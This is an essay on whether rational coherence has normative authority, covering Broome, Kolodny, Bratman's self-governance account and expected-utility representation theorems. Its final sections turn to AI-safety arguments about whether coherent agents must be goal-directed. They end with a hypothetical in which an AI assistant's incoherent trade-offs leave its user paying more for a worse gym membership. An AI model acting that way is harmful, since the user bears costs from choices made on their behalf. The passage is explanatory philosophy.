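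Broome suggests that we can still criticize people for being incoherent, because incoherence is evidence that they lack the rational faculty or do not have it to the highest degree. This is plausible for someone who is often incoherent, but less so for someone with an excellent record who slips once. Her slip is just as incoherent as anyone else's, but it gives us very little evidence about her faculty.

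The would-be poisoner is a harder test for the defence. Suppose he never buys the poison, although he intends to and knows that he must. His rational faculty may have been useful to him elsewhere, but here it would have helped him do something terrible. Wallace (2005), in *Comment on Raz*, describes the dispositions Raz has in mind as virtues of agency, which generally help people do what they set out to do. If the value of these virtues depended on what the poisoner did with them, we should be glad that he lacked them on this occasion. Raz agrees that the outcome is better, but he still calls the failure a blemish because the man fell short of an ideal of rational agency, and this reason no longer appeals to the usefulness of coherence.

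### Why be disposed to be coherent?

A disposition to be coherent may not even be the useful part of the rational faculty. In *Why Be Disposed to Be Coherent?*, Kolodny (2008) uses the name "Myth of Formal Coherence" for the idea that we are subject to requirements simply to keep our beliefs and intentions formally coherent. He proposes instead that people are coherent, when they are, mainly because they respond to reasons. Someone who believes only what her evidence supports doesn't need a separate concern for coherence. She will seldom believe both p and not-p, because evidence that strongly supports one counts against the other.

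Such a concern might not help her much either. If Luke believes both that Quincy Street is safe and that it is unsafe, he can become coherent by dropping either belief. But he may drop the wrong one unless he also pays attention to the turkeys.

This is a strong argument about ideal agents, but people miss evidence and forget what they have concluded. Noticing a contradiction can prompt them to look again. Coherence also helps when reasons leave a choice open. If the shopper has equally good reasons to shop today or tomorrow, she could follow her reasons and still drift between the two plans until she runs out of food. A disposition to take the means to whichever plan she adopts will get her to the shop. Bratman thinks the value of governing oneself provides a further reason for this disposition.

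Kiesewetter accepts Kolodny's emphasis on reasons but, unlike him, holds that rationality has authority. In his 2017 book *The Normativity of Rationality*, he argues that being rational is responding correctly to the reasons one's evidence makes available.

This also changes how we should describe the man with the car. If his evidence supports keeping it, then in Kiesewetter's sense he ought to keep it, even though selling would turn out better. If his evidence doesn't support keeping it, he should not have believed that he ought to keep it. Either way, his reasons don't support keeping his belief while selling the car.

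Kiesewetter holds that incoherent attitudes always include one that goes against the person's reasons. On his view, people therefore have a reason to change some attitude whenever they are incoherent, but coherence itself is not that reason. The poisoner has a decisive reason to give up his plan. But he has that reason whether or not he buys the poison, so it does not explain why he seems to be making an *additional* mistake when he intends to kill, knows that he needs poison, and doesn't intend to buy any. The same difficulty arises for Talia and her grass.

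### An agent with incoherent values

People who defend coherence as useful assume that an agent's goals are clear enough for us to say what would help it achieve them. Katja Grace, who studies the future of AI, has asked what happens when the incoherence is in the agent's values. Suppose a man who starts with an apple and $10 is indifferent between an apple and $1, and also between an apple and $2.

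| Step | What he then has |
| --- | --- |
| Start | An apple and $10 |
| He exchanges the apple for $1 | $11 |
| He buys an apple for $2 | An apple and $9 |

He has lost a dollar and gained nothing, which seems a good reason to reform his values. Grace points out that he regarded each exchange as fair. Together, those judgements imply that $9 and an apple is just as good as $10 and an apple. Why should he trust his view that losing a dollar is bad over his views about the two exchanges?

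Grace adds that the man can combine exchanges like these to move between any two amounts of money and apples without ever accepting something he considers worse, so he seems implicitly indifferent among all of them. If the incoherence spreads to everything he values, he can say that becoming more coherent would be better, but he can equally well say the same of becoming less coherent. Grace allows that the problem might stay within one part of an agent's values. She also observes that slightly incoherent people don't seem to think of themselves as indifferent to everything, and that people seem to become more coherent over time. She asks what favours a move toward coherence over a move away from it.

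The puzzle depends on chaining the man's judgements together, so that if one thing is as good as a second, and the second is as good as a third, then the first is as good as the third. This is a coherence principle, and an incoherent agent may not follow it. He may prefer $10 to $9 while considering both exchanges fair. Then he isn't indifferent to everything, but his values still don't determine which of the three judgements to give up. Losing the money is a cost according to only some of his evaluations.

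In practice, a person's other values usually give them a reason to become more coherent. If the man needs every dollar for his rent, and cares much more about keeping his home than about apples, he has a good reason to revise the prices he will accept. An agent whose values were equally incoherent everywhere would not have this reason. We could still call it incoherent, but it would be hard to find any goal of its own that becoming coherent would serve.

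Nicholas Southwood thinks we should not look for an external purpose for rationality. In 2008 he compared the question "why be rational?" with "why be moral?", which H. A. Prichard had argued rests on a mistake. Prichard thought that people who ask for a non-moral reason to do their duty misunderstand what a duty is. Southwood says that, similarly, we should not doubt the authority of rationality just because nobody has found an independent reason to be rational. He thinks philosophers should instead give an account of rational requirements that makes clear why they have authority by their nature.

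His own account is that rational requirements are demands relative to a person's standpoint, and that someone who complies with them honours her first-personal authority as an agent. This can explain the poisoner's additional mistake without implying that he has any reason to buy the poison. Given his plan, the poisoner faces a demand from his own standpoint, and he neither meets it nor gives up the plan.

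Broome would still ask why demands of this kind provide reasons, when the Catholic rule against eating meat on Fridays may provide none. Southwood can answer that the demands of rationality come from the person's own standpoint, whereas a rule about meat may be one she has never accepted. This is a real difference, but the answer depends heavily on what counts as part of a person's standpoint. We can't say that the man who smokes out of habit honours his own authority by lighting up until we know whether his intention to smoke belongs to his standpoint.

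## Coherence as a condition of governing oneself

Southwood's account starts from a person's standpoint, and Bratman thinks having a standpoint already requires coherence. In *Intention, Practical Rationality, and Self-Governance* (2009), he argues that people normally have a reason to govern themselves, and that this gives them a reason to keep their intentions coherent on each occasion. The argument grew out of his theory of planning, which also became a starting point for formal logics of intention.

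### What plans do

Suppose someone plans to earn a law degree. Because of her plan, she has to work out where to apply and how to pay the fees. The plan also rules out some solutions, such as a job that would keep her abroad all year. On Bratman's theory, intentions are plans of this kind or parts of them, and most plans stay partial until the details matter.

Plans also save thought. In a review of Bratman's 2018 book *Planning, Time, and Self-Governance*, Millgram imagines Timna, who plans to study for an exam for the next couple of hours. She can ignore films, the gym and the chance of a shift at her old restaurant job. Nobody has the time and attention to reconsider everything constantly, and other people couldn't rely on someone who kept reconsidering.

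Desires don't organize people's lives in this way. Bratman (2016), in *The Rational Dynamics of Planning Agency*, points out that people often want things they can't have together, or want an end without wanting the means. The law student may want to spend the same summer in Rome and at a firm in Chicago. But if she *plans* to do both, she can't arrange the summer around either plan. So intentions are subject to requirements that desires aren't. An agent's intentions have to be consistent with one another and with her beliefs, she has to intend the means she believes she must now intend to carry them out, and she needs a reason to drop an intention.

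Bratman first defended these demands by pointing to the benefits of planning. He now thinks these benefits explain why people should be planners, but not why someone should meet the demands in a particular case. Broome likewise distinguished between the usefulness of a disposition and the case for a single act. Millgram calls sticking to a plan when reconsidering would improve the choice "plan-worship", by analogy with the rule-worship of someone who refuses to tell a lie that would do good.

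Stone, in another review of *Planning, Time, and Self-Governance*, doubts that there is a gap to fill. Like Worsnip, he doubts that someone who openly disregards the means has the intention at all. He adds that intentions exist to bring order to action, so the agent's reasons for forming an intention are already reasons to be coherent. But people can intend an end and forget the means, as the omelette-maker does. And the would-be poisoner's reasons for forming his intention were terrible, so they can't explain why he should repair his incoherence.

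### Where a person stands

Bratman's later argument, in *A Planning Agent's Self-Governance Over Time* (2017), borrows Frankfurt's idea of "where (if anywhere) the person himself stands". Frankfurt described an addict who wants a drug and also wants not to act on that desire. In Frankfurt's terms, the addict identifies with one desire and experiences the other as an outside force, so he is on one side of the conflict, however fierce it is. Bratman holds that people govern themselves when their standpoint guides what they think and do.

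Frankfurt first explained identification by higher-order desires. On this view, an addict's desire to stay clean is his own because he wants that desire to move him. But he can step back from the higher-order desire too, which starts the same regress that Korsgaard faced over principles. Millgram (2013), in *Segmented Agency*, notes that this regress tempts philosophers to imagine a self behind the desires that picks a side. Bratman tries to avoid positing such a self by appealing to a person's policies about what to count as a reason and how much weight to give it. A hiring committee might similarly decide to give great weight to a candidate's field and none to seniority.

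This account helps with the man who intends to smoke out of habit. If he has a policy of giving his craving no weight, he isn't governing himself when he lights up, even though he is means-end coherent. If his policies treat the pleasure of smoking as a good reason, the same act may be self-governed. The account doesn't restrict how he acquired his policies, which is a worry if somebody else implanted them.

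Bratman thinks such policies speak for a person because they last and coordinate his other plans, and so help to make him the same person over time. Millgram objects that what holds a thing together need not speak for it, just as a police force may hold a state together without being its spokesman. He also imagines someone who spends every summer refining a policy for giving away a fortune he knows he will never have. This daydream is a lasting part of the man's mind, but it doesn't express where he stands, so a policy can last without speaking for him. But Brunero observes in *Ambivalence, Incoherence, and Self-Governance* that the argument for coherence needs only the intuitive idea that some attitudes speak for a person, whichever they are.

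The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People normally have a reason to govern themselves.
2. To govern herself in some matter, a person needs a place where she stands on it.
3. If she intends an end but not a means she believes she must now intend, or intends two things she believes she can't both do, there is no clear place where she stands on that matter.
4. So coherence is part of governing herself.
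5. So she normally has a reason to be coherent.

The shopper's intention to shop makes shopping part of her standpoint, but her failure to intend to leave seems to exclude it. On this argument, her incoherence is itself a lapse in self-governance, whether or not it leads to anything bad. So the reason applies to her today even if the shop has closed early. It also applies to Talia, whether or not she believes her count of the grass matters, and she can comply by giving up the count.

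The argument also explains why Bratman thinks the reason for coherence lapses when someone can't change his mind. Kieran Setiya's example is a smoker who can't give up his intention to smoke and so, like Ava if she couldn't give up her belief, seems to have an unwanted reason to intend the means. Bratman replies that an intention nobody can revise normally comes from something like compulsion, which prevents the smoker from governing himself in this matter. Brunero answers that an intention might be fixed for some other reason. Perhaps something would stop the smoker from changing his mind if he tried, but he never tries. He then seems to govern himself, and so seems to have the unwanted reason after all. These cases are unusual, but they show that a person can govern himself without being able to drop an end.

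On this argument, coherence is constitutive of self-governance but not of agency in general. The shopper is still an agent while she is incoherent, and the squirrel acts without making plans. In *Planning, time, and self-governance*, a set of replies to critics, Bratman (2021) contrasts his view with Velleman's because his own does not posit a constitutive aim of action. He can therefore treat "why govern myself?" as a sensible question without having to show that anyone who asks it has already accepted the answer. Librizzi (2021), in *Structural rationality for self-governance*, prefers to ground coherence in a constitutivist account of agency, but Enoch's objection applies directly to such an account.

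### Incoherence without confusion, and confusion without incoherence

Brunero argues that the third step is false. In his example, he intends to propose changes to his department's graduate programme and believes that he must first send his colleagues a draft, but he gets distracted and never intends to write one. He is furious with himself, because his values and policies all favour the changes. His intentions are incoherent, but he clearly supports the changes. Bratman considers only the end and the missing means, which alone leave it unclear where the person stands, but the person's other attitudes may make it clear.

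Brunero suggests repairing the argument by adding that self-governance also requires people to carry out their stance. Bratman's 2017 account can already accommodate this, because it requires a standpoint to guide choice as well as to be coherent. Brunero's professor has a standpoint, but it isn't guiding him toward the draft. So the example refutes the third step as it stands, but there is still a good case that means-end coherence is part of self-governance.

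The repair works less well for inconsistent intentions. Suppose Frankfurt's addict intends to stay clean and, in a weak moment, also intends to meet his dealer. He is firmly on the side of staying clean, and he goes home. His intentions were inconsistent until he dropped the second one, but his standpoint prevailed throughout. Bratman could say that the addict's self-government was less secure while he had both intentions, though this would make the fault a matter of degree. In *Synchronic Plan Rationality*, Shemmer (2025) argues more generally that self-governance can't supply a reason for coherence on every occasion. Shemmer thinks we have only general reasons to be coherent, and that these are enough to show how important planning is. That would leave the original gap between the general case and the particular one.

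Brunero also objects that the argument gives us too many reasons. Sally is drawn both to a career in philosophy, which she would find fulfilling, and to a job in Silicon Valley, where she could earn much more to give to charities she cares about. She identifies with both wishes, and she neither prefers one career nor likes them equally. If there is no clear place where she stands, the argument gives her a reason to stop being ambivalent. But her ambivalence seems a sensible response to two good options.

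Frankfurt would accept the result. He calls ambivalence a "disease of the will" and thinks it is as irrational as having contradictory beliefs, because divided people pursue their goals badly. Brunero replies that rationality doesn't require people to take the *most effective* means to their ends. A professor who wants more graduate students in his classes isn't irrational for refusing to bribe them with good grades. Similarly, Sally isn't irrational for pursuing philosophy less single-mindedly because she also cares about charity. Bratman also can't easily say that her reason to avoid ambivalence is real but slight. The demands of coherence are strict, so the reason behind them has to be weighty, and it is hard to see why it would be slight in Sally's case.

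Bratman suggests a better reply in discussing Jean-Paul Sartre's example of a young man who must choose between staying with his mother and joining the Free French. The man thinks that neither value outweighs the other. Bratman says that he can still govern himself when he chooses, because one of his own values guides the choice. Similarly, Sally can decide to become a philosopher and plan accordingly while still feeling torn. She has a reason to settle what to *do* once the time comes to apply, but not to settle how she feels. Brunero uses a similar limit to answer Kiesewetter's objection that people have no reason to take a stand on every possible action. For example, someone with no plans to visit northern Maine can ignore the question of which route from Bangor to Caribou is best.

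This reply separates Bratman's idea of a standpoint from Frankfurt's ideal of wholeheartedness. It also allows someone to be self-governing while having a preferential gap, where they neither prefer either option nor are indifferent between the two. A slight improvement to one option then need not settle the choice. The young man might learn that his mother's house has a pleasant garden and find the decision just as hard.

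### Governing oneself over time

Ulysses has his crew tie him to the mast so that he can hear the Sirens without steering toward them. The plan works, but while the Sirens sing, the ropes rather than his own standpoint control what he does. Bratman concludes that Ulysses manages himself over time without governing himself over time, because governing oneself over a period includes governing oneself at the relevant moments within it.

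Keeping to a decision also raises the question of whether an earlier self is in charge. Nefsky and Tenenbaum, in *Extended Agency and the Problem of Diachronic Autonomy*, describe someone who decides at breakfast to have an avocado burrito for lunch and goes out at noon to get it. He is doing what he decided earlier, but unlike Ulysses, he can reconsider at noon, and his present intention still guides him. A lasting plan isn't enough for self-government, though. Hinchman (2017), in *What on Earth Was I Thinking*, points to an unwilling addict who plans, and whose intentions may be stable but don't make his actions his own. Bratman can agree, because the addict isn't governing himself at the moments when he carries out his plan.

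Governing oneself over time also takes more than a series of self-governed moments. Suppose that Sartre's young man decides to stay with his mother, then reconsiders and decides to fight. Each decision rests on one of his values, so he governs himself each time. But he has "shuffled" from one plan to another without learning anything new, and Bratman thinks this makes him less self-governing over time than if he had stayed. Not every change of plan has this effect. The law student may learn something that gives her conclusive reason to specialize in tort law instead of criminal law. Her larger plan continues, and it would be stubborn to keep to the old specialism.

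To explain why continuity of plans counts as part of governing oneself, Bratman considers the idea that intentions have the function of settling questions across time. Ferrero suggests an objection. Intentions may have to settle a question only while the agent still thinks the considerations strongly favour the plan, and Sartre's young man never thought that. Bratman therefore turns to a comparison with people who act together. When two people share an intention, each intends that they succeed partly through the other's intention, and each intends to fit her plans with the other's. They know that their intentions depend on each other and expect to succeed, and all of this is common knowledge between them.

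A single planner's intentions at different times are linked in a similar way. For example, someone decides in the morning how to answer certain questions at an evening interview. She intends to answer that way through the intention she will have in the evening, and in the evening she sees herself as following through on her earlier decision. Her morning intention can affect her evening one, but not the reverse. The same is true when successive generations build a cathedral, and we still say that they build it together. Bratman therefore says that a planner acts "together" with herself at other times. He rejects Edward McClennen's proposal that she strikes a bargain with her later self, because her earlier self won't be there to respond if the later one breaks it.

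The comparison explains why people might value continuity in their own lives. It less clearly shows that every unexplained change of mind is a failure of self-governance. People who act together can agree to stop, but it would be odd if someone needed her earlier self's permission to change course. Shemmer reports that Sergio Tenenbaum accepts Bratman's argument for consistency at a single time but thinks it fails for consistency over time. The shuffling case somewhat supports that division, since the young man breaks no coherence requirement at any moment.

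### Temptation and the toxin

Willpower is a harder case, because self-governance at a moment and continuity of plans seem to require different things. Suppose someone resolves in the morning to drink only one glass of wine at a party. She knows that at the party she will think it better to drink more, and that she would regret doing so afterwards. Drinking more would break the continuity of her plan, but stopping at one glass would mean acting against her judgement at the time. Yet resisting temptation seems to be a central example of governing oneself.

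Bratman solves this by adding to her standpoint the end of governing herself over time. This end may give her enough reason to shift her standpoint at the party back toward one glass, and her judgement may then follow. He rejects two simpler proposals. One is that she just values steadfastness, but this looks like a taste for mental tidiness. The other is that she tries to bring her judgement into line with her earlier and later ones, but at the party she thinks those are mistaken.

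The end applies only when she is already carrying out a plan and her standpoint, *with this end included*, would support continuing. It can't be to govern herself as much as possible, since that would count against taking a nap. The second condition is close to circular, but it isn't empty, because the end may be too weak to outweigh her interest in the wine, in which case it gives her no support for abstaining.

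If this end can support keeping a resolution, it may also support following through on plans that should be dropped. In a puzzle by Gregory Kavka, someone will receive a large reward if she now intends to drink a disgusting toxin later. She will get the money before she has to drink and will keep it whether or not she drinks. Once she has it, drinking would preserve the continuity of her plan but would be absurd. Bratman distinguishes the two cases by how she would look back on them. She would be glad to have refused the extra wine but would regret having drunk the toxin. In his view, her plan extends to these later reflections, so drinking the toxin wouldn't fit with her standpoint at the end of the plan.

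This gives the right answer about the toxin, but it depends heavily on later regret. Parfit's Russian nobleman expects to become permanently conservative, and he would then regret having given his land to the peasants. On Bratman's test, self-governance over time would not support carrying out the nobleman's youthful plan. The account supports keeping to a plan through a passing temptation better than through a lasting change in values.

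### Whether someone can escape the demands

In *Rational Planning Agency*, Bratman (2017) asks whether a planner who reflected on these demands would still accept them. She knows that planning is generally useful but wonders why she should be consistent now. She notices that consistency, means-end coherence and stability are all conditions of governing herself. This gives the demands a common purpose, so she needn't see them as arbitrary habits. But Bratman's answer again depends on her having self-governance as an end, because otherwise this purpose wouldn't matter to her. *Planning, Time, and Self-Governance* calls that end the keystone of a reflective equilibrium, a state in which a person's norms and considered judgements support one another.

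Millgram suspects this argument begs the question against Raz. If people should be coherent because self-governance is their end, coherence is a means to that end, even if it is part of self-governance rather than a cause of it, and even if plans are by nature subject to these demands. Raz denies that having an end gives anyone a reason to take the means. The argument could rely on the value of self-governance instead, since Raz accepts that people have reasons to do what makes valuable things possible. But then Bratman has to show that self-governance is valuable, and Millgram thinks he only asserts it. Millgram would prefer to say that coherence has to be in place before we can ask where a planner ought to stand. Bratman resists arguments like this, which appeal to what makes agency possible, because he allows that some agents don't plan.

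Millgram also doubts that many people have the end of governing their own lives. Romance novels and thrillers are popular because people like to imagine uncontrollable passions and sudden emergencies. People have children and take jobs with capricious bosses, although both make it harder to plan their lives. With mobile phones, they rearrange their days so often that they hardly have plans in Bratman's sense. These examples show that people care about other things too, sometimes more, but people who do so can still want to run their own lives. Someone may choose to have children as part of a life that she governs.

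In *Segmented Agency*, Millgram raises a different problem about policies. He imagines a Jewish philosopher in Germany in the 1930s who has always trusted his old supervisor, ignored outlandish rumours and kept politics out of his career decisions. These policies once served him well, but following them now would keep him in Germany. If he sees that they are useless and leaves, he seems to be thinking for himself, but no settled policy guides him. According to Brent's (2018) review of *Rational and Social Agency*, Bratman replies that some stable, plan-like commitment must guide such a radical change, or else the man has merely been lucky. A lasting concern for his own safety might be enough, but this is much less like a plan than the policies Bratman started with.

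Bratman accepts that someone could be an agent without having self-governance as an end. But in *Rational Planning Agency* he says that anyone who can plan and govern herself over time is under rational pressure to have that end. The value of self-governance wouldn't create this pressure by itself, because no one can pursue everything that is good. He compares the aim of governing oneself to the concern for other people's good or ill will that P. F. Strawson found behind resentment and gratitude. That concern isn't necessary for agency either, but it is central to how people respond to one another.

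This reply is more persuasive to planners who already care about governing themselves than to those who don't. A planner who doesn't have self-governance as an end can ask why she should yield to the pressure to adopt it, just as she asked why she should be consistent. Bratman can show her that a set of norms and ends support one another, but he can't show that she must accept the set.

She is still open to some criticism. Millgram mentions a battalion commander who lets other people run his life. If the commander intends to carry out an order but doesn't intend a step he knows he must now intend, he makes the shopper's mistake, and Millgram thinks both mistakes should have the same explanation. Bratman could say that the commander governs himself by choosing to obey, as Harriet does when she follows Emma's advice. But even if the commander has never cared about governing himself, he is failing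 by the standard of a goal he has adopted. That failure doesn't depend on self-governance, though self-governance can explain why some people have a further reason to correct it.

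## What representation theorems prove about an agent

The battalion commander's mistake involves an intention, but decision theorists usually leave intentions out. They start from preferences and ask when these are orderly enough to describe with numbers. A representation theorem proves that if someone's preferences satisfy certain axioms, a possible agent who maximizes expected utility would have the same preferences.

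### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved the best-known theorem of this kind in the 1940s. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, states it for a finite set of outcomes. A lottery gives each outcome a probability. The notation L ≽ M means that the agent likes lottery L at least as much as lottery M, and L ~ M means that she is indifferent between them. The lottery pL + (1 − p)N leads to L with probability p and otherwise to N.

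| Axiom | In words | In symbols |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Completeness | She can compare any two lotteries | L ≽ M or M ≽ L |
| Transitivity | Her comparisons form a ranking, without cycles | If L ≽ M and M ≽ N, then L ≽ N |
| Continuity | Some mixture of a better and a worse lottery is exactly as good as one in between | If L ≽ M ≽ N, then M ~ pL + (1 − p)N for some p from 0 to 1 |
| Independence | Mixing two lotteries with the same third one, in the same proportion, doesn't change her preference | L ≽ M if and only if pL + (1 − p)N ≽ pM + (1 − p)N, for any p above 0 and up to 1 |

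If her preferences satisfy all four axioms, there is a function u that assigns a number to each outcome ω so that

L ≽ M if and only if Σ L(ω)u(ω) ≥ Σ M(ω)u(ω).

Each sum is the expected utility of a lottery.

Suppose the law student cares only about which job she gets. A firm in Chicago would be best, a local firm is in the middle, and having no job is worst. We can set the utility of Chicago at 1 and of no job at 0. By continuity, some chance of Chicago, with no job as the alternative, is exactly as good to her as the local job for certain. If she puts that chance at 0.6, the local job has a utility of 0.6. Now she considers turning down the local firm's offer and applying more widely, which would give her a 0.5 chance of Chicago, a 0.3 chance of the local job and a 0.2 chance of nothing. The expected utility is

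0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.68.

This is more than 0.6, so she prefers applying more widely to taking the local job now. By the independence axiom, she can replace the local job, wherever it appears, with the gamble she finds equally good. Her 0.3 chance of the local job then becomes a further 0.18 chance of Chicago, for a total of 0.68. Taking the local job now is only as good to her as a 0.6 chance of Chicago, and the axioms imply that she prefers the larger chance of the better outcome.

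The scale is partly arbitrary. We could multiply every utility by 10 and add 5, giving the jobs utilities of 15, 11 and 5. Applying more widely would then have an expected utility of 11.8, which is still more than the local job's 11. In general, au + b works as well as u if a is positive. So the theorem gives no meaning to the claim that the local job is 60 per cent as good as Chicago. The local job's original utility of 0.6 reflects the risk she would take to get Chicago instead.

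Completeness excludes some agents who seem quite reasonable. Sartre's young man has a preferential gap, so no single utility function represents all his preferences.

### Where the probabilities come from

The student's chances were given, but in 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage proved a theorem that doesn't assume known chances. His agent chooses among acts, and each act leads to a consequence in each possible state of the world. If she would rather stake a prize on rain than on dry weather, we can infer that she thinks rain more likely. Savage derived both a utility function and a single probability function from enough preferences of this sort and some stronger axioms.

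That probability function is unique only if each consequence is equally valuable in every state. Suppose someone is indifferent between receiving $100 if it rains and receiving $100 if it stays dry. Savage's method gives rain a probability of one half. But if money is worth twice as much to her on wet days, when she needs taxis, the same indifference fits a probability of one third, because 1/3 × 2 = 2/3 × 1. We can't determine from her choices between these bets which description is right.

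Savage also separates acts from states, which is awkward when an act affects how likely a state is, as when preparing for an interview makes the student more likely to do well. Richard Jeffrey's theory, whose representation theorem Ethan Bolker proved, treats acts, states and outcomes all as propositions. The value of preparing is the average value of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probability given that she prepares. But in this theory, the agent's preferences usually fit more than one probability function.

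Someone who sees only behaviour has even less information. A drone that sets a pizza down on a motorway may be trying to deliver it using a faulty map, or trying to cause an accident using an accurate one. Levine reports a theorem by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt on how much we can infer if we already know the goal. Suppose an agent wants to cure a patient and must choose between two treatments, and a hidden factor determines which one works. We vary the probability of that factor, tell the agent the new probability each time, and see when it switches treatments. If it always chooses well, we can infer from the switching point how effective it takes each treatment to be. With enough such tests, we can recover a causal model of everything relevant to the goal. But the theorem doesn't show whether the agent contains such a model.

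### What "can be represented as" means

On a realist reading, utilities and probabilities describe graded desires and beliefs that an agent really has and that help explain her choices. On an "as if" reading, they only summarize her preferences. On this second reading, we calculate the expected utility of 0.68 for applying more widely from the student's preferences, so it doesn't explain why she prefers that option.

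The theorems support only the second reading. Meacham and Weisberg (2011), in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, note that we can represent a bank machine as a human teller with a tireless work ethic. They also imagine that Sherlock Holmes maximizes expected utility until a blow to the head gives him the beliefs and desires of his enemy Moriarty. He now wants Irene Adler to be in danger and knows how to put her there, but he still acts to keep her safe because his preferences, which they treat as dispositions to act, haven't changed. The theorem therefore gives the same probabilities and utilities as before, although they no longer match his beliefs and desires.

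Davidson would doubt this story, and his argument from interpretation is a good reason to think that desires and actions can't be completely unrelated. But it doesn't show that they fit together in exactly the way expected utility theory describes, and Meacham and Weisberg present evidence that people's desires and actions don't fit together that way. Many people will drive across town to pay $40 instead of $50 for groceries, but not to pay $2,285 instead of $2,295 for a computer, though both trips save $10. One could say that they get more pleasure from the grocery bargain, but if we count every impulse and bias as part of someone's utility, it is trivial that people maximize it.

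People also break the axioms in experiments. In a problem devised by the economist Maurice Allais, many people prefer $1 million for certain to a lottery with a 0.89 chance of $1 million, a 0.10 chance of $5 million and a 0.01 chance of nothing. They also prefer a 0.10 chance of $5 million to a 0.11 chance of $1 million. The two choices differ only in the outcome that both options share with probability 0.89, which is $1 million in the first choice and nothing in the second. Under the independence axiom, this shared outcome shouldn't affect their preference.

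Meacham and Weisberg reject the realist defense that the theorem describes people approximately, because other theories, such as Kahneman and Tversky's prospect theory, predict people's choices better. A more cautious claim is that the theorem would describe our beliefs and desires correctly *if* our preferences satisfied the axioms. But people like that would be so different from us that we have no evidence about how their minds would work. If belief and desire are instead defined as whatever the theorem assigns, people who break the axioms have neither, and people who satisfy them maximize expected utility by definition, so it makes no sense to tell anyone that they ought to maximize it.

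### From representation to "ought"

Many philosophers have nevertheless used the theorems to argue that people ought to maximize expected utility:

1. People's preferences ought to satisfy the axioms.
2. Anyone whose preferences satisfy them can be represented as maximizing expected utility.
3. So people ought to maximize expected utility.

In Meacham and Weisberg's counterexample, Jones prefers to pour a glass of aged whisky down the sink, although drinking it has the highest expected utility given his actual beliefs and desires. He satisfies the axioms as long as all his preferences match those of some possible puritan. So nothing in the premises implies that he is irrational, even though he is frustrating his own desires. To reach the conclusion, we need to add the realist reading, on which the probabilities and utilities in the representation are the person's real ones.

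Lyle Zynda showed in 2000 that the problem is more serious for beliefs. The axioms single out one *probability* function, but other measures of belief fit the same preferences if we change the rule for combining belief and desire. Meacham and Weisberg give the example f(p) = 1/(1 − p) − 2 for any p below 1. Suppose one woman believes to degree 0.8 that it will rain and 0.2 that it will stay dry. Applying f to these numbers gives 3 and −0.75, which are another woman's degrees of belief. Hers break the laws of probability, but she converts them back to 0.8 and 0.2 before weighing her options, so the two women always make the same choices.

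Zynda concludes that only what these descriptions have in common is real, namely which things a person thinks more likely than others. On this view, someone's beliefs can still violate rules about order, such as the rule that nothing is less likely than a contradiction. Meacham and Weisberg object that Zynda's view gives up too much, because we could no longer say that someone thinks rain *much* more likely than snow. In their example, you would hardly have to think about whether to stake a prize on 2 + 2 = 4 or on George W. Bush being an alien, but you might hesitate between Bush being an alien and Dick Cheney being one. A natural explanation is that your degrees of belief are far apart in the first case and close together in the second.

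Meacham and Weisberg argue that the weaker conclusion, that people ought to choose *as if* they maximized expected utility, only repeats the first premise, because choosing this way is the same as satisfying the axioms. They are right that the theorem then adds no support, but it does make the demand easier to apply, because the student can use three numbers instead of comparing endless lotteries one by one. However, *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* mentions a 2022 result by Camara that, for a large class of utility functions, no agent could feasibly compute choices that comply with the axioms.

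The axioms therefore need separate support, such as arguments that people who violate them end up worse off. Meacham and Weisberg would defend norms of choice the way we defend ethical norms, by testing them against our judgements about cases. In *Decision Theory without Representation Theorems*, Easwaran (2014) prefers to start with probabilities supported by the aim of accurate belief and derive norms for preference from them.

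### The twitching creature

The difference between fitting a description and having goals matters in debates about advanced AI. *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, an introduction to the arguments for expected utility, sums up their results in the words "we can view you as having coherence property Y". Some researchers inferred that a very intelligent AI would maximize expected utility, and so would pursue some goal relentlessly. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah, in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior*, replies that we can view *anything* in this way. Take a creature that just twitches on the ground. Let h be everything that has happened so far, let a be an action, and define

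U(h, a) = 1 if the creature would do a after h, and 0 otherwise.

A utility function can assign 1 to whatever a creature does at each step and less to anything else, so that only the creature's actual behaviour maximizes it. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) points out that even an "agent" that does nothing at all maximizes some utility function. Requiring the behaviour to be the only best way to achieve the supposed goal does not exclude such trivial cases, because *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (2024) shows that any deterministic behaviour is the uniquely optimal solution to some control problem.

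The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem has much more content when an agent has preferences among gambles. As Shah explains, most of its axioms concern lotteries, whereas here we see only what the creature does in a world without chance. The only remaining requirement is a transitive ranking, which we can meet by putting whatever happened at the top. If the creature really had the utility function U, it would prefer a 0.68 chance of making the right twitch to a 0.6 chance. It most likely has no such preference, in which case U describes its movements but not anything it wants.

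*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* accepts Shah's point but adds that if it is a good *idea* to model something as maximizing expected utility, its behaviour will seem goal-directed. This is plausible. We can't write down U until we know what the creature will do in every situation, so we can't use U to predict anything new. But we can predict new moves by Dennett's chess computer if we assume that it wants to win.

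*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) makes this idea precise for a given utility function, such as one that gives 1 for finding some cheese and −1 otherwise. For each average score an agent could achieve, the method takes the most random way of behaving that achieves it. The agent counts as goal-directed to the extent that one of these ways of behaving predicts its actions better than pure chance. An agent that reliably avoids the cheese gets the same rating as one that reliably finds it, although the paper suggests a version that would make the avoiding agent's rating negative. But relative to U, the twitching creature would get the highest possible rating, so we still have to decide which utility functions are worth testing.

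### Pressure towards coherence

Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, agrees that coherence rules out no behaviour, but argues that it can still make some behaviour more likely, because an agent's coherence depends on its inner preferences as well as on what it does.

Grace compares two parked cars. The couple in the first are happy to sit there, while the couple in the second are stuck because they disagree about whether to climb a mountain or swim in the sea. The second car is more likely to drive off once the couple settle their argument. Similarly, if the twitching creature has conflicting preferences and can notice and correct them, it will probably stop twitching.

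In another of her examples, an AI assistant buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week. It upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, then takes a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 for less than the original $5 membership offered. An onlooker could say the assistant just likes agreeing to things. But if it wants the user to have a good membership and save money, it has a reason to change how it weighs the two.

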